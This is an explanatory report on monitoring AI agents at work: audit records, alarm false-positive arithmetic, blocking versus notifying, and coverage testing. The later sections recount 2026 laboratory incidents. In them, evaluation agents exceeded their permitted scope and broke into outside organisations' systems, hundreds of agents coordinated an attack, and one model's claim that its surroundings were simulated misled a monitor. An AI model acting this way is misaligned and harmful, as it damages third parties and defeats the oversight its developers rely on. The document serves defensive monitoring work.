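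The telemetry is only the agent's own report of what it did, but the cloud log shows that the bucket was deleted and which credential the request used. The identity log links that credential to the session. Unless someone copied the credential, the three records prove that this session deleted the bucket and that the cloud provider's permission system allowed it.

The three records don't prove that the deletion complied with policy. They would be the same whether a manager approved the deletion in advance or nobody did, so the verdict at this stage is "undetermined".

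A credential's permissions determine which actions the cloud system will accept. An engineer chose them, perhaps months ago and for a different task, and people often grant more access than a job needs. Policy also contains conditions that permissions often leave out, such as who must approve an action first or what the data is for. An identity log showing that a credential permitted a deletion therefore confirms only that the system would accept the deletion, not that it complied with policy.

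The team therefore needs the approval record.

| What the team finds in the approval system | Verdict |
|---|---|
| An approval for this bucket, given before 10:15:32 by someone entitled to give it | Compliant |
| No such approval, and policy requires every approval to be in this system | Breach |
| No such approval, but managers sometimes approve deletions by telephone | Undetermined |
| A gap in the system's records that morning | Undetermined |

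The approval has to match the action as well as precede it. Hong's test procedure compares a digest of the approved proposal with one of the attempted action. A digest is a short code computed from the content, so changing the recipient or the file changes the code. The procedure also checks each action against the permission in force when the system sent the request. By that standard, an approval given at 11:00 would not make the deletion compliant, and withdrawing a valid approval at 11:00 would not make it a breach.

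The team can avoid the telephone problem by requiring a written approval in one system. If managers record emergency approvals in a separate tool, the team must search both. Bollig gives an example with the same structure, in which two monitors each detect one kind of harmless event and neither detects the fault. When the fault occurs, neither monitor records anything. Someone who reads only one record can't rule out that the other monitor recorded a harmless event, but someone who reads both can tell that the fault occurred.

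Hong's procedure counts a proven violation even when other data is missing, but a clean result requires all the data specified for it. The procedure also counts forbidden requests separately from forbidden changes that took effect. The company's policy should make the same distinction, because an agent that was refused when it tried to delete the bucket did no damage but may try again.

### How many alarms are real

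A team can investigate one deletion by hand, but it needs automatic alarms to choose which sessions to investigate. Suppose the company's agents run 10,000 sessions a week, or six to seven per developer per working day, and 50 of those sessions break a rule. An alarm catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,950.

True alarms: 50 × 0.80 = 40

False alarms: 9,950 × 0.02 = 199

Share of alarms that are real: 40/(40 + 199) ≈ 17%

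Even with a false-alarm rate of 2%, most alarms are false, because compliant sessions outnumber the others by 199 to 1. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, the team spends about 40 hours a week on alarms, 33 of them on sessions that broke no rule. Catching every breach would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 20%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% instead would raise it to 45%.

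A second record can reduce false alarms much further if its errors have different causes from the first record's. The table assumes that an alarm based on the second record also catches 80% of breaches and wrongly flags 2% of other sessions, except in the row where half of the first alarm's errors share a cause with the second alarm's.

| When the team investigates | Real | False | Share real | Breaches missed |
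|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first alarm goes off | 40 | 199 | 17% | 10 |
| Both alarms go off, with independent errors | 32 | 4 | 89% | 18 |
| Both alarms go off, with half of the first alarm's errors shared | 32 | 101 | 24% | 18 |
| Either alarm goes off, with independent errors | 48 | 394 | 11% | 2 |

Two records can be in different files and still not be independent. Suppose an alarm looks for the word "production" in commands, and an agent searches the source code for that word. The command appears in both the telemetry and the transcript, so checking one against the other repeats the mistake of treating the search as access to production. The production system's own log would show that nobody had signed in.

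Requiring both alarms makes the team miss eight more breaches, so the second record is better used to set priorities. The team can first investigate the 36 sessions that both alarms flagged, then a sample of the 203 that only the first alarm flagged, about 4% of which are real breaches.

All these results depend on the assumed rates. If only five sessions a week broke a rule, about 2% of the first alarm's alerts would be correct. A company does not know its own rates until it has tested its alarms on sessions whose status it already knows.

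### Checking before or after

An alarm normally goes off after the agent has acted. A check such as a hook or a deployment gate can instead block the action before it happens.

| | Check before the action | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The agent waits, for milliseconds if a program decides and perhaps hours if a person does | The work continues, and a breach may go unnoticed for minutes or weeks |
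| Cost | Every action covered by the check, including harmless ones | Storage, and staff time for each alarm |
| Error against a compliant session | Stops legitimate work | Wastes a reviewer's time |
| Missed breach | The harm happens at once | The harm continues, but a later search may find it |

A check that runs before each action needs a much lower error rate than an alarm, because a session contains many actions. If each of the 10,000 sessions takes about 40 actions, a check that wrongly refuses one action in a thousand will interrupt legitimate work 400 times a week.

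Muku's memory test also shows that prevention can make agents wait. MemMux kept within its memory limit by allowing at most about five of 12 agents to run at once. Without a limit, all 12 ran at once, but they used twice as much memory and the machine had to move about 2 GiB to disk. Muku did not measure how much longer the work took under the limit, so the test does not show whether the limit was worth the delay.

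A reviewer can see the whole session, the result and the developer's explanation, whereas a check evaluates one proposed action. But review happens after the action, so it cannot restore a deleted bucket or retrieve a customer list that has been sent out. Checks suit actions that are hard to undo and governed by a rule that a program can apply, such as requiring a valid approval before a deletion. Review is better for rules that require judgement, such as a rule that agents read only the files they need.

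Some products combine the two. AZOWL requires approval before certain direct commands run, but its monitor for agents' command shells can flag activity only after it happens. A company should therefore check which kind of control covers each action it wants to prevent.

### Responding to a breach

Informing the user is the mildest response. It requires the least evidence and does little damage if the alarm is false, but the agent keeps running.

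If weak settings caused a breach, correcting them prevents a repeat. Sessions already running may keep the old settings, so the team has to confirm when the change takes effect.

Revoking a credential cuts the agent off from the systems that accept it, even if nobody knows where the agent is running. It also cuts off everything else that uses the credential. Revoking a shared deployment account's credential to stop one session could stop 20, which is another reason to give each session its own credential. After a revocation, some systems still accept tokens they have already issued until those tokens expire.

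Stopping the session is the most disruptive response. It can leave child processes running and destroy work the developer has not saved to her code repository. Before MemMux kills an agent to free memory, it records the latest saved version of the code, a list of changed files and a digest of the changes. Muku tested this once, on one task. The record was accurate and the files remained on disk, but the software could not resume the killed task automatically. Before stopping a session, a security team should also copy the transcript and the process list, because both may be needed as evidence.

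With 199 false alarms for every 40 real ones, stopping every flagged session makes sense only if stopping a real breach prevents about five times as much harm as wrongly stopping a session causes. When two independent records agree, stopping the session makes sense even if stopping a real breach prevents only an eighth as much harm as a wrongful stop causes. One alarm is therefore enough to ask a developer a question, but the team should usually have a second record before it stops her work. A suspected theft of customer data is an exception, because the possible harm is so large.

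### Informing or blocking

Canale and Soulis designed their detector to notify users and never to block anything. When it finds an unapproved agent, it opens a window that lists the user's tools, marks each as approved or not, and links to the company's policy and a contact address. The window has no close button, and the user must tick a box to dismiss it. The detector then logs her acknowledgement with the version of the text she saw. Even after she acknowledges the notice, it returns at every scan for as long as the agent remains.

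They give three reasons. A company that blocks agents before it can find them pushes people towards personal devices and web pages, where it sees even less. Most people who use unapproved agents mean no harm and may not know that a policy exists, so telling them about the policy and the approved alternatives may be enough. Companies already have blocking tools, such as software that prevents certain programs from running, and a detector can supply those tools with evidence.

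The argument about good faith is persuasive when applied to a developer who has installed a coding assistant, but Canale and Soulis tested only whether their software could find agents, not whether the notice changed anyone's behaviour. They also cite a model of AI governance in which prohibition left almost as much risk as the baseline policy. That result depends on assumed parameters and was not observed in companies that banned AI.

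The case for blocking is strongest where harm is quick and permanent. An hourly scan may produce a notice 50 minutes after an agent has deleted a bucket. Nobody reads notices on an unattended build server, and a user who is hiding an agent already knows the policy. A user's acknowledgement of a notice is also weak evidence because, as Canale and Soulis point out, any program running under the user's account can write the same log entry. The agent runs under that account, so it could in principle acknowledge the notice itself.

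False alarms affect both approaches. If the alarm described above sent a notice each time it went off, the company's 300 developers would get 199 false notices a week, and nearly half the developers would get at least one. Canale and Soulis expect a detector that interrupts every build to lose its users' trust within a day. They recommend running it without notices at first, to measure false alarms and complete the list of approved tools. Staff should still be told about this trial. Canale and Soulis explain that in France an employer must tell staff about monitoring beforehand, and a company with at least 50 employees must also consult its works council. An employee's acknowledgement does not count as consent under EU data protection law, because employees are rarely free to refuse their employer.

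The two approaches conflict less than they seem to, because Canale and Soulis leave blocking to other tools rather than reject it. The invented company could block a short list of actions, such as deleting production storage without an approval or connecting to unlisted services from machines that hold customer data. For an unapproved tool on an ordinary laptop, it could start with a notice and a quick way to get approval, then block the tool if the developer keeps using it without asking. Whenever it blocks something, it should tell the developer which rule applied and what she can use instead, since otherwise she has good reason to try the same task on her own computer.

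## Testing how much the monitoring misses

Alarms and notices do not help with sessions that the monitoring never recorded, so the invented company needs to estimate what share of sessions its monitoring records. Its dashboard cannot supply this estimate because it counts only recorded sessions. A week with 10,000 recorded sessions looks the same whether agents ran 10,000 sessions or 15,000. A console may show that 98% of laptops have the monitoring software, but that figure covers only the laptops the company knows about and excludes rented servers.

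Comparing recorded token counts with the provider's bill reveals some unrecorded use, but only on the company's own accounts. Alerts that trigger when a source stops reporting can't detect a source that never started. To estimate what is still missed, the company can run test sessions and check whether the monitoring records them, or compare two sources that find agents in different ways.

### Starting sessions on purpose

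Someone outside the monitoring team lists the kinds of session that might occur. Each combines a place where the agent runs (a Windows laptop, a Mac, Linux inside Windows, a container, a build server, a rented cloud server), a route to a model (the company's account, a personal account, an aggregator, a local model) and a type of agent, from the approved product to a home-made script. Testing every combination is unnecessary, but the awkward ones are worth including.

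Each test session does something harmless, such as counting the files in an empty folder. The tester notes the machine, the user, and the start and end times. Afterwards the monitoring team hands over what it recorded for the period, and the tester looks for each session in those records. A session counts as detected only if its record reached the central store. The tester also notes whether the record named the right user and how long it took to arrive.

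Suppose the tester starts 20 sessions of a home-made agent on build servers and the monitoring records all 20. If the true miss rate for such sessions is *m*, and one miss doesn't make another more likely, the chance of that result is (1 − *m*)²⁰. With a miss rate of 10%, the chance is still 12%, so a perfect score would be no great surprise. The highest miss rate that the test leaves open at 95% confidence is the one at which a perfect score has a 5% chance:

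1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

A system that misses one such session in eight could easily pass. The table gives the same limit for other results.

| Sessions started | Miss rate could still be, if none was missed | Miss rate could still be, if one was missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 60 | 5% | 8% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% |

A team needs about 300 tests without a miss to claim 99% coverage for one kind of session. A script can start the tests, which reduces the work.

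The calculation assumes that the sessions fail independently. If the telemetry exporter is broken on one laptop in seven, a tester who runs all 20 sessions on a single working laptop will receive data from every session and miss the fault. The tester should use 20 different machines and, as with scans, random start times.

A company can calculate overall coverage from its results for each kind of session only if it knows how common each kind is. Suppose tests show coverage of 100% for the approved agent on laptops, 95% for agents on build servers and 30% for home-made scripts. If those kinds make up 80%, 15% and 5% of real sessions, overall coverage is 96%. If they make up 50%, 20% and 30%, it is 78%. The company is least likely to know the share of home-made scripts, because its monitoring misses most of them. It is better to report the three figures separately than to average them with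 guessed weights.

The test also covers only the kinds of session its designers thought of, started by people who weren't trying to hide. The company can improve the test by asking a developer to try to keep a harmless agent out of the records for a week and then explain how she did it. The company can then add the methods that worked to the next test.

### Comparing two sources

An endpoint scan finds 240 agents on the company's machines in a month, and the network logs show 180. When the team matches the lists, 144 agents are on both.

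The network logs therefore picked up 144 of the 240 agents that the scan had found, or 60%. If they pick up the same share of all agents, the 180 they found are 60% of the total:

180 / 0.60 = 240 × 180 / 144 = 300

Together the two sources found 240 + 180 − 144 = 276 different agents. About 24 more were missed by both, so coverage is about 92%. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

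Chance alone would move the estimate by about 14 agents either way. A much larger error comes from assuming that the two sources miss agents independently. An approved product on a managed laptop is easy for both to find, and a script that runs for a few seconds is hard for both. In the table, the company really has 400 agents, half of each type.

| | Agents | Found by the scan | Found in network logs | Found by both | Found by neither |
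|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packaged products | 200 | 180 | 150 | 135 | 5 |
| Home-made scripts | 200 | 60 | 30 | 9 | 119 |
| All | 400 | 240 | 180 | 144 | 124 |

The bottom row has the same three counts as before, so the formula again gives 300. That estimate is 100 too low, and true coverage is 69%. The overlap is mostly packaged products, which makes the network logs look better at finding agents than they are.

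Estimating each type separately removes the error in this example, since 180 × 150 / 135 and 60 × 30 / 9 both equal 200. But the estimate for scripts depends on only nine matches, so chance could move it by 80 or more in either direction. The team also has to know which types matter before it can separate them.

Other mistakes push the estimate up. If the scan covers only laptops and the network logs cover mainly build servers, few agents will appear on both lists, even if each method works well. Poor matching has the same effect. If a renamed laptop or a missing user name hides 24 of the 144 matches, the estimate rises from 300 to 360, although the number of agents hasn't changed. Both lists should therefore cover the same period, count agents in the same way and use the same identifiers.

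The estimate of 300 covers only agents that at least one source had some chance of finding. Neither source can detect an agent that runs inside Linux on a Windows laptop and uses a model on the same machine. The company could have 50 such agents or none, and the three counts would be the same. Only a planted session, or a third source such as a scan inside Linux, would reveal them.

### What the AI laboratories missed

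The laboratories that build the most capable models run more agents than most companies do, and they keep transcripts of the agents' activity. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each learned late that their agents had exceeded their permitted scope and reached other organisations' systems.

| Case | When it happened | When the laboratory learned of it | Who noticed first | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
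| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face, on an unknown date no later than 16 July | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) |
| OpenAI agent and Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 12 August, exact date unknown | OpenAI | 23 September (Australia's prime minister) |
| Three incidents in Anthropic's evaluations | From April, exact dates unknown | 23–24 July | Anthropic, as far as is known | 30 July (Anthropic) |
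| A fourth incident in Anthropic's evaluations | January, exact date unknown | August, exact date unknown | Anthropic, as far as is known | After 31 August (Anthropic) |
| OpenAI agents and a German wiki | Earlier in 2026, exact date unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By 7 September (Reuters) |

In the first case, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced the intrusion before anyone had connected it with OpenAI. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to find out whether its data was affected. Two days later, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its internal systems. Investigators linked that activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, after the two companies compared evidence.

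OpenAI had recorded a good deal before then. An internal team saw agents acting out of bounds in late May. An alert on 27 June led responders to the evaluation involved, but on-call staff advised that it did not need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, responders took the affected service offline and cut off the agents' access. The evaluations resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response.

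All of those events would have counted as successes in a coverage figure, because the monitoring recorded them. The failure came after the alert, in judging how serious it was, and a planted session can test that step too. If a harmless planted session raises an alert at 3 a.m., the tester can see whether the person on call recognises that an agent caused it, finds the agent's owner and knows who is allowed to stop it.

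The Medicare case shows a different kind of miss, because OpenAI had the records but had not examined them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. That was up to 55 days after the event. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, learned of the incident from OpenAI.

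*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review that Anthropic began on 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's announcement two days earlier. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found the three incidents within a day. A misconfiguration had left internet access open in an outside partner's test environment. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

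Casar (2026), a US congressman who had questioned Anthropic about the incidents, wrote that nothing in the company's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught them. He also asked whether anyone at Anthropic or its partner had seen unusual activity before 23 July, and said the company had not answered. Anthropic has stated that neither it nor its partner knew about the misconfiguration, which is a narrower claim than saying that nobody had seen unusual activity.

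### A search that missed an incident

Anthropic's first review examined only the runs that Anthropic believed could have had internet access, and its list of those runs was incomplete. In a later assessment, Anthropic says it found more transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Those transcripts contained the fourth incident, about three months older than the earliest of the first three. A closer reading of the transcripts on the original list would not have found it.

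Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding four known incidents is like running a test with four planted sessions. A search that misses half of all such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16, and the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is 53%. Anthropic also knew about all four incidents when it ran the search, so the result is weaker evidence than four blind tests would be. The breadth of the search is better evidence that few serious cases remain, though the second scan would never have seen an incident that the first scan failed to flag.

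Large fleets also produce too much for people to monitor by reading, so the monitoring depends on programs that have their own miss rates. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) went to OpenAI's premises to study the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the evaluations concerned. About 1,200 of them were in contact with one another, though all were meant to be isolated, and about 700 took part in the attack. The investigators had some 1,300 very long transcripts and six days on site, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data also lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity.

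None of these cases gives a miss rate for the laboratories, because nobody knows how many incidents remain undiscovered. The delays in the table are probably shorter than typical, because the table can't include incidents that nobody has found yet. More incidents may emerge. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI is reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025.

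### Detection and disclosure

How soon a laboratory discovers an incident depends on its monitoring, but the laboratory decides how soon to tell anyone. The two delays can be very different.

OpenAI identified its own agents a week after the Hugging Face intrusion ended, then told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next day. The earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents went undetected for roughly three months. Three days after identifying all three, Anthropic notified its partner and began notifying the affected organisations, and it published three days after that. In the Medicare case, OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, at least 29 days after documenting the incident. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that OpenAI took "way too long".

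OpenAI sent the email to an address for security tip-offs from the public, and staff at Services Australia didn't see it until a daily check almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived.

The German wiki is the least certain case. Nolan (2026) writes in Fortune that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it, and that unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. If they are right, OpenAI's monitoring or staff had detected the incident, but the public wasn't told. An outsider who took the publication date as the detection date would misjudge OpenAI's monitoring in both this case and the Medicare one.

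A company's incident log should record, for each incident, when the activity happened, when it was first recorded, when it first triggered an alert, when a person understood it, and when those affected were notified. Better telemetry can shorten only the first few gaps between these times.

### What the laboratories changed

Before July, OpenAI used other models to read its agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble, mainly in internal coding and much less in research work, where the Hugging Face incident began. It has since extended this monitoring and aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. It has also added sensors on its machines, tripwires, and automated probes, similar to the planted sessions described above, that regularly test whether the controls work. OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious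 alert is false.

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that by late October OpenAI was monitoring all of its frontier training runs that use reinforcement learning, all frontier evaluations and all internal use of Codex. When OpenAI replayed the July incident, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment, more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face's systems. This is a planted test with a single session, and OpenAI built the system after studying the same incident. A September case is more informative because it was new. Within 15 minutes, the system flagged a model that had reached the internet during training, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

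Those figures come from OpenAI. The only outside estimate of its monitoring coverage is from Rein and Kaufman (2026), *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. They spent three weeks examining the system as it stood on 21 July, before most of these changes. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports their finding that roughly 75% to 94% of the agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models on its internal API was eligible for monitoring, with substantial uncertainty in both directions. For internal Codex traffic, the figure was 99.2%.

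"Eligible" is a limited claim, since a monitor can examine a session and still fail to flag it. The difference between the two figures matters more for other companies. A named product with one standard route was almost fully covered, while agents people had built on the API were not. The invented company should expect the same pattern, probably with a wider gap. High coverage of Codex gave OpenAI little protection against an incident that began in research.

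OpenAI also checks for misses among the sessions its monitors pass. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that a first screen looks for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity, and that OpenAI further reviews a random 5% of the sessions that pass it. Frontier reinforcement learning runs and Codex skip this screen and go straight to the next stage. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists audits of internal traffic and tests on simulated attacks among the company's other checks.

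Reviewing a random sample of unflagged sessions is a good way to estimate what an alarm misses, but it takes a lot of time. The alarm in the earlier example flagged 239 of 10,000 sessions a week and missed 10 breaches among the other 9,761. Reviewing a 5% sample of those, or 488 sessions, would take about 81 hours at ten minutes each, and there is a 60% chance that the sample would contain none of the 10 breaches. The company would need either a program to do most of the reading or several months of smaller samples. Neither would cover sessions that the monitoring never recorded.

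Anthropic's earlier practice shows the same weakness. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It doesn't give the sample size. If the sample had been 10%, an incident confined to a single run would have had a 90% chance of escaping review, and three of the four incidents were confined to a single run.

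Anthropic now runs a classifier during its cyber evaluations that blocks attempts to leave the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. The company asks outside partners to verify the environment's isolation before every evaluation and to monitor each run continuously. It has extended its after-the-fact monitoring to "most other forms" of internal use of its frontier agents, but has not published the percentage covered.

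Anthropic tested several monitors on the recorded incidents. The new blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards missed one of the most serious cases, because the model had written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true. The monitor had the full transcript, so better coverage would not have helped. This is another reason to check an agent's account against a record the agent did not write.

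### How far this applies to ordinary companies

Most of these incidents arose in cybersecurity evaluations, where trouble is much more likely than in a developer's everyday work. The laboratory asks the model, which is sometimes unreleased, to break into something, and removes the usual safeguards to measure what the model can do. Anthropic adds that such evaluations reward persistence and creativity in getting round obstacles, and that laboratories run them many thousands of times, so even rare behaviour will appear.

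Safeguards seem to account for much of the difference. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the rate at which models compromised systems outside their task could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level when the models ran with the Codex product's instructions and software. OpenAI has an interest in that result, and it repeated the same kind of evaluation rather than observing customers, but a reduction is plausible. A company can't use the number of incidents at a laboratory to forecast how many its own agents will cause.

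The Medicare case is closer to ordinary use. The agent lacked the safeguards of a public product, but its task was to research medical spending, which an analyst might routinely ask an agent to do. The agent went outside its permitted scope after failing to get data from another source. Failure also played a part in the Hugging Face incident. No model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves.

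Agents in ordinary companies also receive tasks they can't complete, perhaps because a file is missing or a permission was never granted. If the invented company can review only some of its unflagged sessions, it could sensibly start with those that ran for a long time after repeated refusals. It should still choose part of the sample at random, because it can't estimate the overall miss rate from only the sessions that already looked suspicious.

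The invented company's monitoring is weaker than a laboratory's in some respects. A laboratory can read its models' reasoning in full, keep every transcript and search hundreds of millions of them later. The company's transcripts expire after 30 days by default, and it cannot see sessions on personal accounts. If it heard in July about a problem that began in April, it might no longer have the records to check whether its own agents had the same problem.
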